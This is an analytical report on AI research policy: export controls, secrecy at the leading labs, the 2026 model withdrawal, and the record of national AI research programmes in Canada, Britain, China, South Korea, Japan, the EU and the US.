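Late in 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. The controls probably contributed to that gap, but so did much larger American budgets. Some chips also get past the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND pointed out in January 2025 that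 controls take time to work because companies keep using the chips they already own. Chinese AI research has therefore never had to do entirely without American chips.

### Secrecy at the leading laboratories

In recent years, companies have probably closed off more AI knowledge than governments have, by not publishing it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its number of layers and the mix of its training data. The company's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all of these, as well as the hardware and training method, and cited competition and safety as the reasons. OpenAI also withheld most of this information about o1. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold some papers on generative AI for six months before publishing them.

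Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though some of the companies and questions had changed.

It is hard to measure how much this secrecy has harmed outside researchers, because it grew gradually and everyone outside the companies lost access at about the same time. A good study would need to compare fields where companies stopped publishing with similar fields where they didn't.

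### Legal limits on models and collaboration

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both cases. An executive order issued in June asks companies to voluntarily give the government early access to top models and states that it creates no licensing requirement.

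The withdrawal affected two models that people used through Anthropic's service. It didn't restrict published papers or downloaded model weights, such as Qwen's, which nobody can withdraw in this way. It lasted nineteen days, which is too short to show up in publication data, but a researcher halfway through an experiment could have lost an essential tool without warning.

Members of Congress have proposed going much further on collaboration. Chen and Esposito cite one such bill, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, which Senator Jim Banks and Representative John Moolenaar introduced in May 2026. By the end of that month, *Science* had reported on a proposal to ban all research collaboration between the United States and China. The China Initiative showed that scientists may withdraw from joint work even without a ban. Chen and Esposito argue that such restrictions are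 becoming less effective as Chinese patents draw more on Chinese science.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

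The draft therefore leaves GRPO and the existing Qwen models available to everyone. The risk for other countries is that Chinese companies might delay or withhold the weights of future models, even if the government rarely refused a licence.

### How far the older cases apply to AI

Researchers can now read a new paper within minutes, so a ban on joint research would not bring back the 500-day wait for German journals. Iaria and colleagues point out that the main difficulty now is finding the best work among millions of papers. Consistent with this, the China Initiative seems to have hurt people who lost collaborators more than people who only read American research.

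Unpublished methods are more like the journals that didn't arrive. Secrecy may even be worse, because an American biochemist in 1917 knew that the German journals existed and could read them later, while an outsider may never hear of a method that a company uses internally. The wartime losses were also largest for scientists who relied on the very best papers, so thousands of published AI papers may be a poor substitute for a few important methods that companies keep secret. But outsiders can learn something about how a product works from the product itself. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1-preview, about a quarter of the time the German chemistry journal took to reach Harvard in 1917.

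The finding that people mattered more than facilities should be treated with more caution. German universities could rebuild bombed laboratories, and most science in the 1930s needed little equipment. An AI laboratory under export controls may have excellent researchers but be unable to buy the chips they need to test their ideas at full scale. Chinese developers' complaints suggest that computing power is now a serious limit, though nobody has compared its effect with that of losing researchers in the way Waldinger did.

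An engineer recruited from another company can pass on an unpublished training method within weeks, much faster than the German chemists changed American patenting. But the method may be out of date within a year or two, so a country would have to keep recruiting or have enough people of its own to develop it further.

Soviet mathematics is the case least similar to AI today. Chinese and American researchers still read each other's papers, and many Americans build on Chinese model weights, so their methods remain similar. Those methods could diverge if both countries stopped publishing.

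## What national programmes for original AI research have achieved

A government that fears losing access to foreign research can pay for more research at home. Several have tried this with AI, some for more than forty years. Their results are hard to compare because some wanted new theory and others wanted a working national model.

| Place | Main public support | Original methods | Who gained most | What still comes from abroad |
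|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Small research groups from 1983; C$125 million strategy in 2017 | AlexNet; attention for translation | American companies | Chips, leading models |
| Britain | University research; public supercomputers | Deep reinforcement learning | Google | Chips, investment |
| China | Fast-growing research budgets | GRPO; multi-head latent attention | Chinese developers, then everyone | The best chips |
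| South Korea | 200 billion won contest; 4.7 trillion won planned | None widely adopted yet | Too early to tell | Chips, architecture |
| Japan | Over ¥50 billion for one project in 1982–92 | Early convolutional network; evolutionary model merging | American companies | Chips, many base models |
| European Union | Shared grants and supercomputers | Latent diffusion | Start-ups in London and Germany | Chips, cloud computing |
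| United States | Civilian and military grants | Temporal-difference learning; Transformer | American companies | Researchers, chip manufacturing |

The table credits a place with any method invented there, regardless of who paid for the work. In Britain and China, private companies paid for most of the best-known work.

### Canada

CIFAR is a Canadian research charity funded by government grants and private donations. It began funding AI in 1983, and its support helped bring Geoffrey Hinton from Pittsburgh to Toronto in 1987. It pays researchers at different universities to meet and work together for years, and has no laboratory of its own. In 2004, when neural networks were out of fashion, it backed a small group under Hinton that included Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal.

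The group's first well-known result came in 2006, when Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train a deep network one layer at a time, because training every layer at once usually failed. Within about six years, faster chips, more data and better-designed units made this step unnecessary, but it had drawn researchers back to deep networks. Hinton's laboratory then produced AlexNet, and Bengio's produced attention for translation. A funder that expected lasting methods within five years would have stopped before these results appeared.

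Canada's large AI budgets came after these inventions. The federal government launched a national strategy in 2017 with C$125 million, mostly for institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. It promised up to C$443.8 million more in 2021 and another C$2 billion for computing in 2024. The inventions are therefore evidence only for the smaller grants that preceded them.

Most of the commercial benefit of Canada's AI research went abroad. Element AI, a Montreal company that Bengio co-founded, raised about US$257 million before the American company ServiceNow bought it in 2020. Jim Hinton, a Canadian patent lawyer, found that foreign companies owned about three quarters of the AI patents he linked to the Toronto and Montreal institutes. The government has since given Cohere, the Toronto company that Aidan Gomez helped found, up to C$240 million for computing. Cohere planned to spend it at an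 Ontario data centre that CoreWeave, another American company, would run. Canada kept Bengio, several strong research groups and a steady supply of students, but its early lead in research did not make it independent.

### Britain

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not lived up to its promises, and the council cut its support. Funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, on which government and industry spent about £350 million over five years. The programme concentrated on chips, software and expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, and it produced none of the methods behind today's language models.

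DeepMind owes more to a charity than to a national programme. In 1998 the Gatsby Foundation, which David Sainsbury set up, paid for a small unit at University College London to study learning in brains and machines. Hinton was its first director, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met there before they started DeepMind. Private investors and then Google paid for the company's best-known work, which therefore ended up under American ownership.

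Recent British programmes mostly buy computing power. Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, opened in Bristol in 2025. That year the government also announced a Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million to build up British companies. Both are too new to have produced a foundational method, and Isambard-AI adds to Britain's reliance on Nvidia.

### China's spending and its critics at home

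China is the best test of whether spending more can make a country's research original. Its total research spending grew by an average of 10% a year between 2021 and 2025, or about 61% over the five years, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). Only about 7% of that spending goes to basic research, compared with roughly 15% in the United States. The Party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 call for basic research to receive a larger share and steadier support. In July 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told members of China's two main academies to keep producing major original and disruptive results, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026).

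Xi Jinping had been more critical the day before, telling the same academies that China still had gaps in original innovation, an unbalanced mix of talent and too much wasteful or duplicated spending. Liang (2026), in *Xi calls for innovation system overhaul to beat China’s global tech rivals*, adds that he wanted to attract more people from overseas while talent was moving between countries.

Xi's remedies don't all favour original theory. He wants evaluators to judge researchers by the quality and effect of their work, which could help people with unfashionable ideas. But he also called for an "application-oriented approach" in which industry raises the scientific questions. That could disadvantage research like Barto and Sutton's work on temporal-difference learning, because they would have struggled to name an industry that needed it in 1981.

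The Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, has also published a mixed assessment. In *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the journal's economics desk and CCID, an institute under the industry ministry, judge that China has reached the first tier of global AI development, but they also set out structural weaknesses. The Taiwanese site TechNews found it remarkable that so senior a publication had put its name to such a report (*中國 AI 產值破 1.2 兆人民幣，官媒為何自揭四大硬傷？*, 2026).

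Most of the Chinese methods that foreign laboratories have adopted came from companies. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek, and Alibaba paid for Qwen. Public money helped earlier, by training people. In 2021 the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built Wu Dao, then one of the largest language models. Tang Jie, who led that work, helped found Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin worked on Wu Dao before he started Moonshot. Chinese research has become more original as public budgets have grown, but private investment, the supply of graduates and the stock of chips have grown too, so nobody can say how much of the change is due to the budgets.

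Self-reliance has advanced more slowly in hardware. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* reports that Meituan, a delivery company, has trained the first trillion-parameter model to use only Chinese chips, on a cluster of 50,000. The same newsletter corrects press reports that DeepSeek's and Zhipu's latest models had already been trained this way. Large Chinese companies had meanwhile begun to buy more of their export-controlled Nvidia B300 chips directly instead of through intermediaries, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Chinese companies can also use computing power from overseas cloud services, DW reports.

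Chinese officials often argue that foreign restrictions will force the country to become self-sufficient. Cai Cuihong, who studies American policy at Fudan University, is more cautious in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She expects costs to rise first, replacements to come later, and a leap in ability to come much later, if at all. If companies duplicate each other's work or build poor substitutes, she thinks the restrictions could make the gap permanent.

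### Huang's plan to move research into companies

Huang Ping argued in 2025 that China should build on its strength in applying technology, but he now treats basic research as urgent. In July 2026 he called the contest with the United States a "knockout game" (Zhou, 2026, *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*). He thinks state universities and institutes have most of China's best AI researchers but judge them by rigid measures that discourage risky ideas. He wants the leading company in each branch of AI to take over basic research and the training of talent, free of the existing rules for evaluating scientists. He also wants strong state support for open-source AI.

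DeepSeek's work supports part of his case. The company developed GRPO and its memory-saving form of attention without waiting for grant approval, and it could test both on large models. But three interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities were lead authors on the GRPO paper. University groups also produced LLaDA, the text-diffusion model, and the Tsinghua study that questioned whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. A company that sells reasoning models has little reason to pay for research like the Tsinghua study.

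Companies can also decide to publish less of their research, as the leading American laboratories did. If China moved its basic research into companies and those companies did the same, its universities would lose both the research and the knowledge of how to do it. Huang's support for open source may reduce this risk, but released weights seldom show how a company trained a model. A safer version of his plan would give university researchers long placements in companies and let them publish the results.

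### Whether institutions rule out Chinese leadership

Di Guo and Chenggang Xu, economists at Stanford, argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026) that no reform of research funding would be enough. They say industrial revolutions have only begun in advanced capitalist democracies. In their view, a revolution needs a long series of inventions that build on one another, and these depend on independent courts, private investors who take risks, open debate and customers who can afford each new product. The Chinese Communist Party controls courts, banks, universities and even private companies. Such a state can concentrate resources on a single success, such as the Soviet Union's Sputnik or China's DeepSeek, but they doubt that it can keep such successes coming.

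Their most distinctive argument is that demand for AI is greater in the United States, where high wages give companies a strong reason to automate, than in China, which has weak consumer spending, excess capacity and falling prices. They point out that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while the leading Chinese models each had between 10 million and 150 million monthly users and earned little from them. Low revenue leaves less money for computing, and fewer users provide less data for improving models.

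The historical claim is too strong. Only a small minority of British men could vote during the first industrial revolution, and imperial Germany, where parliament could not choose the government, led the world in chemicals during the second. Guo and Xu also note that major AI prizes almost never go to breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions. But prizes come long after the work they reward. Barto and Sutton received the Turing Award in 2025 for work they had begun more than forty years earlier, so the list of winners is weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories can do now.

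Other researchers have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argued in 2024 that China was no longer merely copying others in AI and was closing the gap quickly. She pointed to Tsinghua University, whose staff and graduates had started several of the leading companies. ITIF campaigns for a stronger American industrial policy, so it has a reason to stress China's progress. Luong writes that Chinese laboratories have developed architectural and training advances that are now industry standards, and that cheap open models and Chinese manufacturing strengthen each other. Both points counter the claim that DeepSeek was an isolated success.

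The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a country can keep inventing good methods without leading an industrial revolution, as Canada did. Guo and Xu's warnings about weak demand and scarce chips are reasonable for the economy as a whole, but the record since 2024 is evidence against their doubt that China would keep making advances.

### Chinese alternatives to language models

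Some Chinese researchers think China should stop following the American approach to AI altogether. The best known is Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 after 18 years there and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence with government support. Zhu compares language models to parrots, which repeat what they have heard. He prefers the example of a crow that drops nuts on a road so that cars crack them, then waits for the traffic to stop before collecting the food. The crow has seen very few examples but understands cause and effect and knows what it wants.

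Zhu calls this approach "small data, big task". His institute's main demonstration is Tong Tong, a virtual girl who lives in a simulated home. Her designers gave her built-in values, such as curiosity and a liking for tidiness, and she chooses her own tasks to satisfy them. If she sees spilled milk, she may look for a cloth without being told to. The institute compared her first version, shown in January 2024, to a child of three or four, based on tests that Zhu's own team designed. No leading laboratory elsewhere has adopted the approach.

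The Chinese Academy of Sciences has tried a less radical change. In September 2025 its Institute of Automation released SpikingBrain, whose artificial neurons send a signal only when their input passes a threshold, much as biological neurons do. Most of them send no signal at any given moment, which should save energy on suitable hardware. The team trained it on chips from the Chinese company MetaX. But SpikingBrain is still a language model, and the team built the smaller version starting from the weights of a Qwen Transformer.

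William Hannas and colleagues at CSET have warned American officials that this variety of approaches could give China an advantage if language models stop improving. Pursuing alternatives is sensible insurance, but language models have kept improving so far, and the alternatives remain well behind them on almost every task that both can attempt.

### South Korea and the meaning of "from scratch"

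South Korea's science ministry started a contest in 2025 to build national AI models, aiming for about 95% of the performance of the world's best. According to Yoo (2026), in *LG, SK, Upstage teams move to next round*, the ministry wanted to avoid becoming technologically dependent on foreign AI leaders. It gave five teams computing power and other support and planned to cut the number to two. It also required each team to build its model from scratch, and a dispute soon began over what "from scratch" meant.

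On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of a Korean AI company, claimed that another Korean company, the start-up Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B from a model by China's Zhipu. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he found a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' layer-normalisation weights.

High similarity between such weights is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they usually start at 1 and often stay positive and close together. Suppose two unrelated models have the weights (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0). Cosine similarity, a common way of comparing lists of numbers, gives a match of 99%, entirely because both lists average 1.0. Subtracting that average from every weight leaves (0, 0.1, −0.1, 0) and (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0), which have a correlation of −0.5.

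Upstage replied the next day by opening its training logs and checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, told about 70 visitors that a team could borrow ideas about architecture but not another model's trained weights. Ko apologised. Critics also noticed that SK Telecom's model resembled one of DeepSeek's. SK Telecom answered that only the code for running the model was similar, according to Digital Today.

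The ministry largely agreed with Kim, and it eliminated Naver, Korea's largest internet company, from the national competition. Naver had used open-source encoders, the parts that turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process. The licences allowed this, but the ministry required teams to begin training with new weights, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Naver accepted the decision and declined to compete again.

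*CHERRY* (2026), a paper by a Korean team, distinguishes between control of the training recipe, of the architecture, and of the weights and tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces). A team can control one without the others. The Korean team trained its 12-billion-parameter model from random weights, but its largest design adapts weights from elsewhere.

The encoders Naver had downloaded did not make the company urgently dependent, since nobody could have taken the weights back. The ministry's rule makes more sense as a way of building skill, because engineers who have trained every part of a model will find it easier to replace one or to notice a flaw in a foreign method. But the rule concerns where the weights came from and has little to do with where the ideas came from. Upstage's next model, Solar Open 2, has Korean weights, but most of its design came from abroad. It mixes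 linear and softmax attention and sends each token to 8 of 320 small experts, plus one shared expert. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 250B* also lists about two million hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, which came from abroad as well.

The August 2026 results showed that the contest gave little reward for original architecture. Motif Technologies had joined after the first round with its own architecture, tokenizer and optimiser. It scored 47 on an independent index of model ability, the best of the four remaining teams, but the ministry eliminated it after users gave it low marks for convenience. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that the leading American model scored 63. Korea's best therefore reached about 75% of the top score instead of 95%.

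Korean teams did better on Korean tasks. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model averaged 85.4 on a set of Korean tests, compared with 84.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and 67.0 for Upstage's previous model. Upstage chose the tests and compared its model with cheaper rivals rather than the best available, but the improvement over its own previous model within a year is large.

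The government had spent about 200 billion won when it began to reconsider the programme, according to Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). It will still choose two winners in February 2027, and in March it plans to start a separate programme with more than twenty times as much money, 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this will pay for 10,000 Nvidia chips and the rest for training data. About 83% of the money for a national model will therefore go on American-designed hardware. Companies must match the state's investment.

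The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, has also lowered the target. He told reporters on 2 October 2026 that competing as equals with rich American companies was unrealistic, and that he was aiming for something close to China's best open models (An, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that anyone would use the first programme's models if the second succeeds (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). That is a fair objection to the models as products, but the first programme may still have been worth its cost if the engineers it trained go on to staff the second.

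### Japan

From 1982 to 1992, Japan's trade ministry spent more than ¥50 billion on the Fifth Generation project, an attempt to invent a new kind of computing. Its researchers built computers with many processors to run logic programs, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given the facts that Hana is Ken's mother and Ken is Yui's father, and the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother, the computer can work out that Hana is Yui's grandmother.

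The machines worked, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people needed special ones. Writing enough rules for everyday knowledge also proved far harder than expected. The project trained many Japanese computer scientists and published its software for free. It also alarmed other governments, which set up programmes such as Alvey in response. The Japanese idea that lasted, Fukushima's convolutional network, came from a broadcaster's laboratory three years before the project began.

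Since 2024 Japan has mostly subsidised computing power for companies through a programme called GENIAC. One of those companies, Sakana AI, developed a method that combines the weights of existing models, using an evolutionary search to find the best mixture. This suits a country with fewer chips. In 2024 Sakana merged a Japanese language model with two that were good at mathematics. The three models had scored between 10% and 30% on Japanese word problems, and the merged model scored 52% without new pre-training. All three were derived from Mistral 7B, a French company's open model, so the method is original but needs somebody else's weights.

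In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government would offer about ¥1 trillion over five years to a new company, backed by SoftBank and Preferred Networks, that would build a trillion-parameter model. The plan is to catch up, and any new method would be a by-product.

### The European Union

The European Union has had more success funding individual researchers than joint AI projects. The European Research Council gives scientists in any subject up to about €2.5 million over five years and lets them choose the topic. National grants work similarly in Germany, where Robin Rombach, Björn Ommer and colleagues at universities in Heidelberg and Munich invented latent diffusion in 2021.

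A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. Working on every pixel is slow, so the German method first compresses the image. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, this reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384, or 48 times fewer. The network removes noise from the compressed version, and a decoder expands the result. Stability AI, a London company, paid to train Stable Diffusion, a large model using this method, on Amazon's cloud in 2022. Several of the inventors later started Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, so Germany kept some of the people and part of the business.

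Shared European projects have mostly built models and computers. OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with €37.4 million for about twenty organisations, which are training open models for all the EU's official languages. Its budget is less than a fiftieth of what South Korea plans to spend on its new programme. JUPITER, a supercomputer in western Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, opened in September 2025, and the European Commission wants to put €20 billion towards several much larger centres. None of these projects has yet produced a widely used architecture or training method. They may still help, because a group like the one in Munich would no longer need a company to pay for its largest experiments.

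### The United States

The United States has been cutting the kind of grants that paid for reinforcement learning research. In 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) ended more than 1,500 grants, and the Trump administration asked Congress to reduce the agency's yearly budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress refused and approved $8.75 billion in January 2026. The budget fell only slightly, but researchers now have much less confidence that a grant will run for its full term.

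The administration proposed to spare AI from most of the cuts, but this protects future AI less than it seems to. Some of Barto's NSF grants came from programmes outside AI, and a government that funded only what it already recognised as AI would not have awarded those grants.

American companies can easily replace the money lost to the cuts. Private investors put about 33 times as much into American AI in 2025 as NSF received for all of science. But few companies or investors would fund an unfashionable theory for thirty years. If the cuts do damage, they will probably reduce the number of doctoral students first and the number of new methods only much later.

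### Which kinds of support the cases favour

Long grants to good researchers who choose their own problems have the best record. CIFAR's group, the Gatsby unit and Barto's laboratory were all small, and their funders waited ten years or more. But people remember these groups because they succeeded. If twenty countries each backed such a group, and each group had a 10% chance of producing a foundational method, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would succeed. The policy would then look wise in the country that succeeded, even though it would usually fail elsewhere. Nobody has made a full list of comparable groups that produced nothing, so the true success rate is unknown.

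Patience alone is not enough, because the Fifth Generation project also lasted ten years and famously failed. Its ministry chose the technology in advance, whereas CIFAR chose people and let them abandon layer-by-layer training when a better method appeared. This is a plausible reason for the different results, but one failure and a few successes are too few cases to confirm it.

The case for public computing rests more on need than on results, because most public AI machines are only a few years old. Many foundational methods began at a modest scale. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards, and DeepSeek tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. Universities could run experiments of that size on a fairly small national machine. Buying enough chips to compete with the largest companies is a different policy, and Korea's first contest suggests that dividing the chips among several teams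 doesn't make those teams competitive.

Keeping researchers seems to matter more than keeping companies. Montreal lost Element AI but kept Bengio and his students, and Edmonton kept Sutton after DeepMind closed its laboratory there. Researchers in both cities still do original work. Governments have less control over whether researchers stay than over grants, because a researcher may leave for a salary ten times as high. Part-time posts can help, as when Hinton kept his position in Toronto during most of his years at Google.

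Canada and Germany found that publishing research openly does little to keep profits at home. But it lets a country benefit from other people's improvements and attracts researchers who want colleagues to read their work. DeepSeek gained both benefits after it released R1. Followers gain even more. Upstage, for example, could build a competitive Korean model within a year partly because Chinese companies had published so much of their architecture. A small country that stopped publishing would keep only a small amount of work secret, and might find it harder to recruit people who can understand research done elsewhere.
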